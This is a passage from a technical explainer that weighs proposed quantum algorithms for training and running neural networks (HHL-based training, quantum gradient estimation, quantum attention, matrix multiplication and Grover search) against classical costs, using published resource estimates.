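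Markidis tested the method by matching DNA sequences that descend from the same parent. In an idealized calculation with 32 sequences, 8,192 samples, half the number of fragments in the data, gave 99% correct matches. The label can thus be right well before the query is accurate, as Zhao and colleagues had suggested. But even a smaller version, with nine qubits and 1,024 samples, needed a circuit more than a million layers deep, and merging repeated samples reduced it only to about 418,000. Markidis considers circuits this deep impractical on current devices. Fault-tolerant machines could run them, but the number of layers would still grow with the data.

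The method also saves the wrong kind of memory for training a language model. Zhao and colleagues correctly point out that memory has become a bottleneck in AI, since the largest models have grown much faster than the memory of the chips that run them. But during training, those chips hold the weights, gradients and intermediate results of a deep, non-linear network, and the proven tasks all use linear models. The training text needs little storage by comparison. Fifteen trillion tokens at four bytes each take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few disks. The method suits data that is too large to store, such as the output of the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists keep perhaps one event in a hundred thousand.

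The method also doesn't save time when memory is plentiful. Its running time grows at least in proportion to N, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory to hold the data has a comparable running time and may be faster in practice, because its gates are faster. The number of samples also grows with the square of the number of queries, which adds to the running time. An algorithm that queries a table of a trillion entries a thousand times, with a total error of 1%, would need around 10²⁰ samples, or several million passes over the text used to train Llama 3. Many of the small rotations can be done in any order, so a machine with more qubits might apply large numbers of them at once. Zhao and colleagues expect that this could greatly shorten the running time, but they have not yet worked out a design.

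## Solving a training run as one system of linear equations

Loading weights into a quantum computer and reading them out are both slow, so a quantum training method gains most if it loads and reads them only once for many updates. One proposal does this by turning about a hundred steps of gradient descent into a single system of linear equations, which a quantum computer solves with the HHL algorithm. Phillips's claim that exponential speedups for training already exist in theory is based mainly on this proposal.

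### The HHL algorithm

A system of N linear equations has the form Ax = b, with a known N × N matrix A, a known list b and an unknown list x. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) showed that a quantum computer can sometimes prepare x as a quantum state in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of N.

Their algorithm uses the eigenvectors of A, the directions that A stretches or shrinks without turning. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue, λ, is the factor by which A stretches or shrinks it. If b is written as a sum of eigenvectors, dividing each one by its eigenvalue gives the solution to the equations.

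The quantum computer starts with b in the amplitudes of log₂ N qubits. It applies the operation exp(iAt) for a superposition of many times t, turning the phase of each eigenvector's amplitude at a speed set by its λ. This step, called phase estimation, leaves an estimate of each λ in a second set of qubits. The computer then rotates one extra qubit so that its amplitude for reading 1 is C/λ, where the constant C is small enough to keep every such amplitude at or below 1. Finally, it reverses the phase estimation and measures the extra qubit. If the reading is 1, the first set of qubits holds x.

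Suppose that b is 0.6 times an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 plus 0.8 times one with eigenvalue ½. The solution is then 0.6 times the first plus 1.6 times the second. With C = ½, the amplitudes for measuring the extra qubit as 1 are ½ and 1, so the two parts become 0.3 and 0.8, the same ratio as in the solution. The measurement gives 1 with probability 0.3² + 0.8², or 73%. Otherwise the computer has to start again.

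The running time is roughly

log(N) · s² κ² / ε

where s is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of A, ε is the error in the output state, and κ is the condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues in size. One factor of κ arises because small eigenvalues take longer to measure accurately. The other arises because the extra qubit may read 1 with a probability of only about 1/κ², which takes about κ repetitions to overcome, even with a quantum technique that boosts the chance of success.

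The conjugate gradient method, a standard classical solver for sparse systems, takes about N s κ log(1/ε) steps. With s = 10, κ = 100 and an error of 1%, and ignoring constant factors, the quantum method needs about 2 × 10⁹ steps for a million equations and the classical one needs 5 × 10⁹. For a trillion equations, the quantum count doubles, while the classical one rises to 5 × 10¹⁵.

Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015) improved on the original algorithm in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence on precision*. They avoided phase estimation and replaced the factor 1/ε in the running time with a power of log(1/ε). This makes an accurate state faster to prepare, but estimating a number from it by repeated measurement is as slow as before.

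No one is likely to find a classical algorithm that matches HHL on every system HHL can handle. Harrow and colleagues proved that any quantum computation can be rewritten as a sparse linear system, so such an algorithm would let classical computers simulate quantum ones efficiently. But the proof is little evidence that HHL would beat classical algorithms in any particular application, because the systems it produces are highly artificial.

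### Aaronson's conditions

Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, an essay that Nature Physics published as *Read the fine print* (2015), listed four conditions for the exponential speedup:

1. The computer can load b quickly, which may need a QRAM or a simple formula for the entries.
2. It can apply exp(iAt) quickly, for example because A is sparse and its non-zero entries are easy to look up.
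3. The condition number stays small as the system grows.
4. The user wants only a summary of x, such as its largest entries or its overlap with another list.

If any of these steps takes time proportional to a power of N, the exponential speedup is lost. Reading even a single chosen entry of x generally takes about N repetitions.

Aaronson also thought that many comparisons with classical computers were unfair. HHL can't solve an arbitrary linear system, so it should be compared with the best classical method for the restricted problem it does solve. He knew of only one attempt to work through all four conditions for a real application, a calculation of how radar-like waves scatter off smooth objects. Even there, the researchers could say only that they had found no equally fast classical method.

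His other example was a quantum algorithm that decides which of two clusters a data point belongs to by estimating inner products in about log(N)/ε steps. The data is easy to load only if no list is dominated by a few entries. For such lists, classical random sampling gives the same answer in about log(N)/ε² steps, so the quantum speedup is quadratic rather than exponential.

### Very wide networks

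Some neural networks lead to linear equations without much rewriting. If the layers are extremely wide, each weight moves so little during training that the network's output changes almost linearly with the weights. Theorists can then calculate the trained network's predictions without following the individual updates. For n training examples with a list of labels y, the prediction for a new example is

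f = k · K⁻¹y

where K is an n × n table of how similarly the network treats each pair of training examples, and k lists the same measure between the new example and each training example. Finding K⁻¹y means solving n linear equations, however many weights the network has.

In *A quantum algorithm for training wide and deep classical neural networks*, Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd (2021) proposed solving these equations with a descendant of HHL. They showed that K becomes easier to invert as the network gets deeper. Its condition number approaches 1 and its off-diagonal entries shrink, so they could set all but about log n entries in each row to zero with an error of order 1/n. If the training data is already in QRAM, the solver's running time grows as a power of log n. The user only needs to read out the sign of one number, which indicates which of two classes the new example belongs to.

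They tested the approximation on ordinary computers with up to 512 images of handwritten digits. It matched the accuracy of the full network, and the number of measurements needed grew slowly enough to preserve the speedup. The method fits Aaronson's conditions better than most proposals do.

However, the same features make the problem easier for classical computers. In the simplest version of the approximation, Zlokapa and colleagues drop all the off-diagonal entries, which leaves no equations to solve. The prediction is then the sign of the inner product k · y, and Aaronson showed how to estimate quantities of this kind by sampling. Zlokapa and colleagues point out that known dequantization methods for low-rank matrices don't apply to K, which has full rank. But a matrix with a condition number near 1 takes only a few multiplications to invert, and Jaques and Rattew found that classical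 sampling works for some sparse problems of that type. The quantum algorithm may therefore not have an exponential advantage.

The setting is also far from a frontier model. The network sorts examples into two classes, and each prediction requires another quantum computation because the method doesn't read out the weights. In the extremely wide limit, a network doesn't build new internal features as it trains, and building them is a large part of why deep learning works.

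### Rewriting gradient descent

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models*, which Nature Communications published in 2024, deal with gradient descent in networks of ordinary width. They start by approximating each update with a polynomial. Let u be the list of d weights, measured from some reference point. Then

u(t+1) − u(t) = F₀ + F₁u + F₂(u⊗u) + …

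where u⊗u is the list of all products of two weights. F₀ is the gradient at the reference point times −η, the negative learning rate. F₁ is −η times the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, and F₂ contains third derivatives.

The terms with products make the equation non-linear, and HHL solves only linear ones. Carleman linearization, a technique from the study of differential equations, gets around this by treating every product as a new variable. Take a single weight with the update

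u(t+1) = 0.9u + 0.02u²

and call its square v. Squaring the right-hand side gives 0.81v plus terms in u³ and u⁴. Dropping those terms leaves two linear equations:

u(t+1) = 0.9u + 0.02v
v(t+1) = 0.81v

Starting from u = 0.5, the original rule gives 0.1878 after ten steps, and the linear pair gives 0.1870. Keeping u³ as a third variable would reduce the difference.

A model with d weights has d² products of two weights and d³ products of three. For a trillion weights, counting products of up to three gives about 10³⁶ variables, far more than any classical computer could store. A quantum state of 120 qubits has enough amplitudes for all of them, which is why the method appeals to quantum researchers.

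The next step is to write the updates as one system. If ŷ(t) is the list of all weights and products after t updates, A is the matrix of coefficients and b contains F₀, the equations are

ŷ(0) = starting values
ŷ(1) − (I + A)ŷ(0) = b
…
ŷ(T) − (I + A)ŷ(T−1) = b

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The unknowns are the weights and products at every time from 0 to T. A classical computer would naturally solve these equations from top to bottom, which is equivalent to running gradient descent. HHL treats them as a single matrix equation and produces one quantum state that encodes the whole history. For a trillion weights and 100 updates, this state needs about 127 qubits.

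Reading out the trained weights takes two stages and uses only the part of the state for time T. The user first measures many copies to find which weights are non-zero. If r weights are non-zero and of similar size, this takes about r log r measurements, because many measurements repeat weights already found. A second set of measurements, in randomly chosen bases, then gives the weights' values and signs. The number of copies needed grows with r³/ε².

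Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the solver's running time grows as T times a power of log d, where T is the number of updates and d is the number of weights. The saving is exponential in d but not in T. Doubling the number of updates at least doubles the running time, as in classical training.

### Sparsity and dissipation

The theorem applies only if most weights are zero and the number of non-zero weights doesn't grow much with the size of the network. Each weight's update must also depend on only a few products of other weights, or the matrix A will have too many non-zero entries per row. Liu and colleagues cite research on pruning, which removes unimportant weights from a trained network, as evidence that large networks can meet these requirements.

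The other main condition is dissipation, which means errors shrink over time. Dropping the higher products introduces a small error at every update, and each later update multiplies that error by I + A. In the one-weight example the multiplier is about 0.9, so old errors fade. With a multiplier of 1.1, an error would grow almost 14,000-fold in 100 updates.

In a network the multipliers depend mainly on the Hessian. Errors shrink in directions where the loss curves upwards (positive eigenvalues), provided the learning rate is small, and grow in directions where it curves downwards (negative eigenvalues). If the loss curves upwards in every direction, the system is fully dissipative and the condition number is at most 2(T + 1), because the original matrix has a size of at most 2 and its inverse consists of the powers of I + A from 0 to T, each with a size of at most 1.

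Real networks have many almost flat directions and some that curve downwards. Liu and colleagues have a second theorem for such networks, which requires only that the shrinking directions outweigh the growing ones. The solver filters out the ill-conditioned part of the problem, and its running time grows with T² instead of T. Liu and colleagues leave parts of the filtering procedure for future research.

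They tested dissipation on a ResNet, an image-recognition network, with 7 million weights and 100 categories of image. They trained it in the ordinary way, kept the largest 10% of its weights, and then continued training while tracking the Hessian. An estimate of the linearization error fell at first, but it soon rose exponentially as directions with growing errors took over. Their remedy is to read out the weights every 100 updates and load them again, which resets the error to zero but reduced the network's accuracy. If QRAM were available, they would also train classically for ten updates between quantum stretches, which helps the accuracy recover.

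The larger test used a ResNet with 103 million weights. The researchers calculated the Hessian only once, right after removing 90% of the weights, because repeating the calculation during training would have taken too much computing power. Upward-curving directions clearly dominated. The researchers infer from the smaller network's behaviour that the errors would stay manageable in the larger one too.

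These tests ran on ordinary computers and examined the conditions for the quantum algorithm, not its speed. The method as tested would also replace only a small part of a training run, because both networks had already been fully trained classically before they were pruned. For a language model, that would mean completing pretraining on classical computers and using the quantum computer only to adjust a pruned version. The adjustment would proceed in stretches of 100 updates, with a readout after each stretch, while a frontier run has hundreds of thousands of updates.

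Liu and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They assume an explicit polynomial for the updates, which may not be possible to write down for a complicated network. They also claim a speedup only over known ways of running gradient descent, not over every classical way of training a good model. Still, they suggest that training classical networks may become a main application of quantum computers.

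### What the method would cost

*Towards identifying possible fault-tolerant advantage of quantum linear system algorithms* (Tu, Dubynskyi and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed estimate for HHL in general. Junyu Liu, who led the training proposal, co-wrote it. By this estimate, the quantum method could overtake a single desktop processor at between 2³³ and 2⁴⁸ equations, or roughly 9 billion to 280 trillion. It would take about 100,000 physical qubits and ten days. The estimate leaves out loading and readout, and assumes that physical qubits make one error in 100,000 operations, about a hundredth of the error rate of good present-day gates.

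Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, applied this cost model to the training proposal. They considered a stretch of 100 updates, with products of up to three weights, and made the comparison at three levels. For a network with 100 non-zero weights, they found these crossover points:

| What the quantum side includes | Classical rival | Weights at crossover | Time at crossover |
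|---|---|---|---|
| One run of the solver | Conjugate gradient on the same equations | About 10³ | About 10⁹ seconds |
| The solver with data access and readout | Conjugate gradient on the same equations | About 10⁶ | About 10¹⁹ seconds |
| The full pipeline, with one classical gradient | Ordinary gradient descent | About 10²¹ | Over 10²⁰ seconds |

The first row follows from a short calculation. The quantum computer builds exp(iAt) out of simpler operations, each of which simulates a matrix with one non-zero entry per row. The number of these simulation calls is

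Q = √(320/3) · π κ² s / ε²

For 100 updates, κ is 2 × 101 = 202. Wolf and colleagues take s to be about 3r², where r is the number of non-zero weights. With 100 such weights, s is about 30,000, as expected if each update can involve every product of two of them. With an error of 1%, the number of calls, Q, is about 4 × 10¹⁴. Each call needs 18 log₂ N + 645 T-gates, where N is the number of equations. A network of 1,000 weights leads to about 10¹¹ equations, so each call needs about 1,300 T-gates and the whole run needs about 5 × 10¹⁷. At 10 nanoseconds per gate, the run would take 5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 165 years.

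The quantum solver would be slightly faster than the conjugate gradient method, but only because both have to solve the enlarged system of 10¹¹ equations. Nobody trains networks that way. By the formulas in the same paper, ordinary gradient descent would perform the 100 updates in about three minutes on the same processor.

Reading out the weights then multiplies the quantum time, because it takes r³/ε² copies of the output state, and each copy takes a complete run. For r = 100 non-zero weights and an error ε of 1%, that is 10¹⁰ copies. A run for a million weights takes about 7 × 10⁹ seconds, so the total is about 7 × 10¹⁹ seconds.

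### Why one gradient is enough to restore linear growth

The full comparison includes the work of finding the equations' coefficients. One of these, F₀, comes from the gradient at the reference point, which an ordinary computer has to calculate by backpropagation. This takes time proportional to d because the calculation involves every weight.

For the ResNet that Wolf and colleagues use, with batches of 2,048 images, one gradient takes about 1.8 million operations per weight. Their reference processor performs a billion operations per second, so the times in seconds are roughly

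Gradient descent, 100 updates: 0.18d
Quantum pipeline: 0.0018d + 1.8 × 10²⁰

The last number is the solver and readout time for very large networks, which depends only on the logarithm of d. The two times are equal at about d = 10²¹ and 1.8 × 10²⁰ seconds, or nearly 6 trillion years. Wolf and colleagues put the crossover time above 10²⁰ seconds in their results, but their conclusion gives over 10¹⁹ seconds and over 10²⁰ weights. Their formulas support the larger figures, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

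Beyond the crossover, both times grow in proportion to d, so the quantum method's exponential advantage shrinks to a constant factor. Gradient descent needs 100 gradients to the quantum method's one, so the quantum method can be at most 100 times faster. Longer stretches would raise this limit, but they would also increase the condition number and give linearization errors more time to grow.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it includes only the gradient. The equations also need the Hessian and the third derivatives, which Wolf and colleagues assume are available from formulas with no extra computation. A dense Hessian for 7 million weights has 49 trillion entries. The amount of computation would fall only if a compact rule could generate the coefficients as the solver needed them, perhaps because of symmetries or because each weight interacts with only a few others. Wolf and colleagues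 know of no such rule for ordinary dense networks.

The quantum computation also grows with the number of non-zero weights, r. A single run grows with r² and the number of copies with r³, so the total grows with r⁵. To keep an advantage over a method that grows with the total number of weights, d, r has to grow more slowly than the fifth root of d, which is about 250 for a trillion weights. When Wolf and colleagues kept 10% of the weights, as in the ResNet tests, they found no crossover once they included readout.

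Their formulas imply that readout for the 7-million-weight ResNet itself, with its 700,000 surviving weights, would take about 3 × 10²¹ copies. Each copy would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, close to the age of the universe. The same 100 updates by gradient descent need about 10¹⁵ operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in under a minute.

### Faster processors and better quantum algorithms

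Several of these assumptions favour the quantum computer. Wolf and colleagues assume a classical machine that performs a billion operations per second, which is extremely slow, and a quantum computer that takes 10 nanoseconds per T-gate, which is extremely fast. At a microsecond per gate, every quantum time would be 100 times longer. They also assume an unlimited supply of magic states, the specially prepared qubits that T-gates consume, and ignore the resources needed to prepare them. They ignore failed runs and measurements that return a value from before the last update. Finally, they assume full dissipation, although they call it an unnatural requirement for typical networks.

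Other assumptions make the quantum computer look slower. The estimate uses an older solver whose running time grows with κ²/ε². Liu and colleagues had in mind a newer one whose running time grows with κ log(1/ε), but nobody has published a comparable error-corrected estimate for it. If its constant factors were the same, it would be about 440,000 times faster in this example. The estimate's readout method also requires 10¹⁰ copies. The simpler formula d/(4ε²) for reading out a list, with 100 entries in place of d, gives 250,000 copies, but it uses a looser measure of error and leaves out the extra measurements for signs, so the true reduction would be smaller.

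A realistic classical rival changes the result much more than the choice of processor might suggest. A cluster that completes 10²⁶ operations in four months performs about 10¹⁹ per second, ten billion times as many as the reference processor. Putting that speed into the formulas gives the following crossover points for the full pipeline, still with only 100 non-zero weights:

| Quantum method | Crossover against the reference processor | Crossover against the cluster | Time on the cluster |
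|---|---|---|---|
| As in the published estimate | 10²¹ weights | 10³¹ weights | 8 trillion years |
| With the newer solver | 2 × 10¹⁵ weights | 3 × 10²⁵ weights | 15 million years |
| With the newer solver and cheaper readout | 3 × 10¹⁰ weights | 6 × 10²⁰ weights | 300 years |

Today's largest models have around 10¹² weights. Language models use larger batches than the ResNet, which increases the classical work per weight. With four million tokens per update, the crossover sizes would fall by a factor of about 13, which is small compared with the gaps in the table.

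Wolf and colleagues suggest that running many processors in parallel could greatly shorten the crossover times, but this holds only if the quantum computation also runs in parallel. A faster cluster alone speeds up gradient descent at every network size, so the quantum computer catches up only on an even larger network, and its running time does not shrink. Nobody has shown how to split a quantum linear solver efficiently across machines, but the copies needed for readout are independent, so separate quantum computers could produce them. With the newer solver, the more efficient readout and 250,000 fault-tolerant quantum computers working at once, the crossover against the cluster would be at about 2 × 10¹⁵ weights and nine hours. That network would still be more than a thousand times larger than today's models, and all but 100 of its weights would be zero.

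A network that sparse would also be easy to train without a quantum computer. If pruning has already decided which 100 weights survive, a classical program can update those and ignore the rest. At the same compute per weight, this would take about 18 seconds on the reference processor, however many zeros the network contained. Current hardware handles scattered non-zero weights inefficiently, but the slowdown is tiny compared with the factors above. A quantum advantage would require cases where training can also revive weights that pruning removed, so that a classical program has to keep checking all d weights. In those cases the quantum method also needs coefficients for all d weights, and getting them takes the same classical gradient that removed the exponential advantage.

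## Computing gradients and matrix products within a training step

More modest proposals keep ordinary gradient descent and use the quantum computer for only one part of each update, such as finding the gradient, multiplying matrices or computing attention. They need neither the long polynomial model nor very sparse weights, but the quantum computer has to deliver results at every update, and often at every layer.

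### Estimating a gradient with one evaluation

Stephen Jordan's *Fast Quantum Algorithm for Numerical Gradient Estimation* (2005) showed that a quantum computer can estimate the gradient of a function with a single evaluation, even if the user can't inspect how the function works. Finite differences, the classical method of changing one variable at a time, takes d + 1 evaluations for d variables, or 2d for a more accurate version that moves each variable in both directions.

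The computer prepares an equal superposition of points on a small grid. It evaluates the function on the whole superposition and shifts the phase of each point's amplitude by an angle proportional to the function's value there. If the grid is small enough, the function is almost linear across it, so the angle changes at a nearly steady rate in each direction. That rate gives the partial derivative in that direction. A quantum Fourier transform converts these rates into numbers that the user can read.

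Suppose that there are two variables with slopes of 3 and 5, in suitable units, and eight grid positions for each. The amplitude at position (a, b) turns by

2π(3a + 5b)/8

This splits into one factor for a and one for b, so the computer can transform each variable's set of three qubits separately. Measuring the first set then gives 3, and measuring the second gives 5.

Each partial derivative has its own qubits, so the method doesn't violate Holevo's bound. For a trillion weights and eight bits per derivative, the output alone takes 8 trillion logical qubits. The grid must also shrink as the number of variables, d, grows, because small curvatures in many directions add up. By Jordan's error formula, the grid's width is proportional to 1/√d, so a trillion weights require roughly 20 more bits of precision in the loss than a single weight.

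András Gilyén, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Nathan Wiebe refined the method in 2019 with formulas that combine several evaluations to cancel errors from curvature. They also studied functions whose values the computer holds as phases or probabilities. *Quantum gradient estimation of Gevrey functions* (2019) explains that such values need different methods from digital numbers. Computing the gradient for a quantum circuit's adjustable angles takes more than one evaluation, and the number of evaluations grows with the square root of the number of angles. A conventional network's loss is an ordinary number, so Jordan's single-evaluation result applies to it in principle.

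### What backpropagation already does

The saving from d + 1 evaluations to one is a saving over finite differences, which developers don't use to train neural networks. Backpropagation finds every partial derivative for the work of about three forward passes, since the backward pass takes twice the arithmetic of the forward one. For a model with a trillion weights, the methods compare as follows:

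| Method | Work, in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Finite differences | About 10¹² |
| Backpropagation | About 3 |
| Jordan's algorithm | About 2, on a quantum computer |

The last figure is two because the quantum computer has to run the network's steps in reverse after evaluating the loss, to erase intermediate results that would otherwise destroy the interference. Even a threefold saving would be negligible compared with the 10¹³-fold cost handicap that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for quantum operations.

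*Quantum algorithms* (2023), a survey of applications and their end-to-end resource requirements, similarly cautions that the benefit of quantum gradient estimation depends on how hard the gradient is to find classically. *On quantum backpropagation, information reuse, and cheating measurement collapse* (2023) also relates Jordan's algorithm to backpropagation for classical, reversible functions.

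Backpropagation can also differentiate the functions that Jordan's method handles, provided their steps are smooth arithmetic. Jordan's method needs a quantum computer to evaluate the function in superposition, which is possible only if someone has written the function as a circuit. Its steps are therefore known, and ordinary software can differentiate them one at a time.

Second derivatives leave more room for improvement. Newton's method uses the Hessian to choose better steps than gradient descent, but the Hessian of a trillion-weight model has 10²⁴ entries. Gundlach and colleagues discuss inverting it with quantum linear algebra, perhaps exponentially faster than by classical methods. Each step still takes time at least proportional to the number of weights when loading and readout are included. They think this may beat classical versions of Newton's method, but that showing an advantage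 over gradient descent would require much more work.

### Inner products and a stored training history

*Quantum algorithms for feedforward neural networks* (Allcock, Hsieh and colleagues, 2018) proposed speeding up the arithmetic inside backpropagation rather than replacing it. Each artificial neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights and adds the results (an inner product), then applies a non-linear function. A classical computer does one multiplication per connection, so training takes time proportional to TME, where T is the number of updates, M the number of examples per update and E the number of connections.

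The quantum computer estimates each inner product from two quantum states. If it can prepare these states quickly from QRAM, the time per neuron barely depends on the number of inputs. The total time for one example then grows with the number of neurons, N, rather than with E. The estimate is an ordinary binary number, so the non-linear function is easy to apply. A classical computer runs the layers in their usual order and stores each layer's results in QRAM for the backward pass.

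The weights are harder to handle, because writing all E of them into QRAM takes E steps. Allcock and colleagues avoid storing them. In gradient descent, each example changes the weight between two neurons in proportion to a·δ, where a is the output of the first neuron and δ is the error signal at the second. A weight is therefore a sum over the training history:

W = −(η/M) · Σ a·δ

The QRAM stores the outputs and error signals from every earlier update, and the quantum computer uses these to reconstruct rows of weights as quantum states as needed. The starting weights must be stored in the same form, which makes the initial matrices low-rank.

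Reconstructing the weights adds a factor of √(TM) to the running time. Compared with standard training, the quantum algorithm takes this many times as many steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors:

√(TM) · (N/E) · (log(1/γ)/ε) · R

Here ε is the permitted error in each inner product, γ is the probability of exceeding it, and R depends on the lengths of the vectors involved. An advantage requires the product to be well below 1.

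Allcock and colleagues simulated the effect of the errors on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the network was 96.8% accurate, compared with 96.9% after standard training. The term log(1/γ)/ε was 30 and R was about 25. They then applied similar values to AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012. AlexNet processed about 10⁸ examples in training and had about 3,000 connections per neuron in its final layers. The quantum algorithm would need about 1,000 times as many steps as standard training. Allcock and colleagues acknowledge that it can't compete in this case, but say it could have an advantage with other plausible networks and datasets.

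Large language models have become less suited to this method. In a transformer, each token adds its own term to the training history, so TM is about 15 trillion for Llama 3. Llama 3's layers are over 16,000 wide, so E/N is about 16,000. If the other two factors stayed at 30 and 25, the quantum algorithm would take about 180,000 times as many steps as ordinary training, before counting the slower hardware.

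The history would also contain around 4 × 10²⁰ numbers, about 900 million times the number of weights. Adding up this history directly to get the finished weights in ordinary memory would take two operations per weight per token, a third of the computation in standard training.

Allcock and colleagues also describe a classical version. Their QRAM stores vectors in the same binary trees that Tang used for recommendation systems, so an ordinary computer can estimate the inner products by sampling. Its running time also grows with N instead of E, so this improvement doesn't require a quantum computer. But the classical running time replaces (TM)^1.5 with (TM)², 1/ε with 1/ε², and R with a term at least as large as R². For the 2012 image network, the classical version would be about a million times slower than the quantum one, and neither would be faster than standard training.

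The quantum algorithm looks better for running a trained network than for training one, because the √(TM) factor disappears once the weights are in QRAM. With the same values for the other factors, it would process a token through Llama 3's dense layers in about a twentieth as many steps as the classical algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider savings of this kind too small to make up for slow quantum hardware.

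### Attention and transformer layers

To compute attention, a transformer gives each token three lists of d numbers, called its query, key and value. The inner product of one token's query and another's key is a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values. For all n tokens together, this is

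softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. Because there are n² scores, the standard method takes about n²d operations. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) notes that a method which didn't compute every score could in principle take only about nd, and this would benefit classical computers too.

In 2023, Yeqi Gao and colleagues proposed a quantum algorithm for attention when only k scores per token matter. It uses Grover's search to find those scores. Gundlach and colleagues quote its step count as about n^1.5 · k^0.5 · d + nkd. With a million tokens (n) and k = 100, that is about 100 times fewer steps than the standard method. *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the speedup applies only to sparse attention, not to the full calculation.

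Sparsity depends on the text and the model. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) gives the example of identical keys, which make attention uniform, so no small set of tokens can receive most of it. Even if a few tokens do receive most of the attention, an algorithm still has to find them. Checking every key takes time proportional to n for each query, and Grover's search offers a quadratic speedup over this.

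Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum linear algebra is all you need for Transformer architectures*, designed quantum circuits for a whole transformer layer. They assume that the weights are already trained and that the computer can access each matrix through a block encoding, a circuit that contains a scaled-down copy of the matrix as one corner of a larger operation. The more a matrix is scaled down, the more times the circuits must be repeated, so the running time depends on the sizes, or norms, of the matrices. The circuits approximate the layer's non-linear functions with polynomials and produce a quantum state whose d amplitudes are the output for a single token.

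Measurements on open models, including Llama 2, suggested that the norm of the input matrix grows roughly with √n, where n is the number of tokens. Under this and several other conditions, Guo and colleagues find that a quantum computer could process one token in a single-layer model of width d with about d^1.5 · √n queries to the inputs. A classical computer takes about nd + d² operations. For a million tokens and a width of 10,000, the quantum method needs 10⁹ queries and the classical one 10¹⁰ operations. But the quantum count leaves out logarithmic factors, including the square of log₂ n, which is about 400 here and could easily cancel the tenfold advantage.

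The theorem also uses a modified softmax, which divides the attention scores by a bound on their size instead of by √d. This keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no token can receive more than e² (about 7.4) times as much attention as another. In trained language models, however, attention is often sharply concentrated on a few tokens.

A full model has many layers, and each one needs the previous layer's outputs for all the tokens. Guo and colleagues say that simply joining their circuits would often make the running time grow exponentially with the number of layers. They suggest measuring the outputs after each layer and loading them back into QRAM. Measuring one output takes about log(d)/δ² runs for an error of δ in each amplitude. With a width of 10,000, a typical amplitude is 0.01, so an error of 10% means δ = 0.001 and about 9 million runs. For a million tokens, one layer would take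 around 10²² queries, compared with 10¹⁶ classical operations.

Training also needs these results for the backward pass. A classical computer saves them as it goes, but a quantum computer cannot copy an unknown quantum state, so it has to measure each result or compute it again. It also has to output a gradient entry for every weight. Guo and colleagues leave training for future work and warn that repeated weight updates may require many additional measurements. They do not claim a provable end-to-end advantage even for running a trained model.

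Some newer designs change the model to reduce this work. *Quantum Attention by Overlap Interference* (2026) replaces the softmax with a polynomial and computes the loss from two measured quantities, so it doesn't need to read out every token's result. Numerical tests supported an advantage in training complexity for long sequences. But the design trains a parameterized quantum circuit, so it would replace a conventional transformer rather than speed one up. *A Survey of Quantum Transformers* (2025) describes another design that omits the softmax. *Towards Fault-Tolerant Quantum Deep Learning* (2024) keeps the softmax, but measures running time in queries to data that is already encoded. Its output is also a quantum state, so loading the data and reading out the result would take additional time.

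### One layer of width 10,000

Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying dense matrices. Suppose a layer has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs and processes 10,000 tokens at once. Its forward pass multiplies two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, which takes 10¹² multiplications and about as many additions. Gundlach and colleagues put the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 processor at about 2,000 trillion operations per second and its rental price at $2 to $4 an hour.

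The general quantum method they consider takes about n²/ε steps for two n × n matrices, compared with n³ for ordinary multiplication. They estimate that a dollar buys about 100,000 error-corrected operations, performed in one second, on a superconducting machine. With an error of 1%, and assuming that QRAM is free, the comparison is:

| Method | Steps | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 processor | 2 × 10¹² | 1 millisecond | About $0.000001 |
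| Quantum multiplication | 10¹⁰ | 28 hours | $100,000 |
| Hypothetical quantum method with one step per output | 10⁸ | 17 minutes | $1,000 |

The hypothetical method in the last row would be very hard to improve on, because the next layer needs all 100 million entries of the product. Even at 10 nanoseconds per step, a quantum computer would need a second, 1,000 times as long as a single H100. Real training software runs well below the processor's peak speed, but that changes the comparison by only a small factor.

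The existing quantum method would break even on cost at an error of 1% only once the matrices were about 10¹⁵ wide. Gundlach and colleagues varied the constant factors in their model from a thousandth to ten thousand times their default values, and the quantum advantage for dense matrix multiplication almost always still came after 2050.

Quantum computers have a larger theoretical advantage when multiplying a matrix by a single vector, because the output is only n numbers. Under the conditions of the HHL algorithm, the work could fall from n² steps to about n, a 10,000-fold reduction for this layer. But that is far smaller than the handicap of 10¹³, and developers rarely process one vector at a time. They combine many tokens into a batch, which lets a conventional processor load each weight once and use it for every token in the batch.

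## Quadratic speedups for search and optimization

Gradients and matrix products are hard to speed up partly because their outputs are so long. A search has a short answer, such as the index of the best setting among a million, so reading it out takes almost no time. Grover's algorithm can speed up any search in which a computer can check the candidates, but only quadratically.

### How Grover's algorithm works

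Suppose exactly one of N inputs passes a test, and there is no way to tell which one without running the test. A classical computer has to try the inputs one at a time, about N/2 of them on average. Grover's algorithm runs the test about (π/4)√N times. For a million inputs, that is about 785 runs instead of 500,000.

The quantum computer starts with an equal superposition of all N inputs, so each has an amplitude of 1/√N. It then repeats two steps. First, it runs the test on the whole superposition and flips the sign of the amplitude of the input that passes. Second, it reflects every amplitude about the average, m, replacing each amplitude a with 2m − a.

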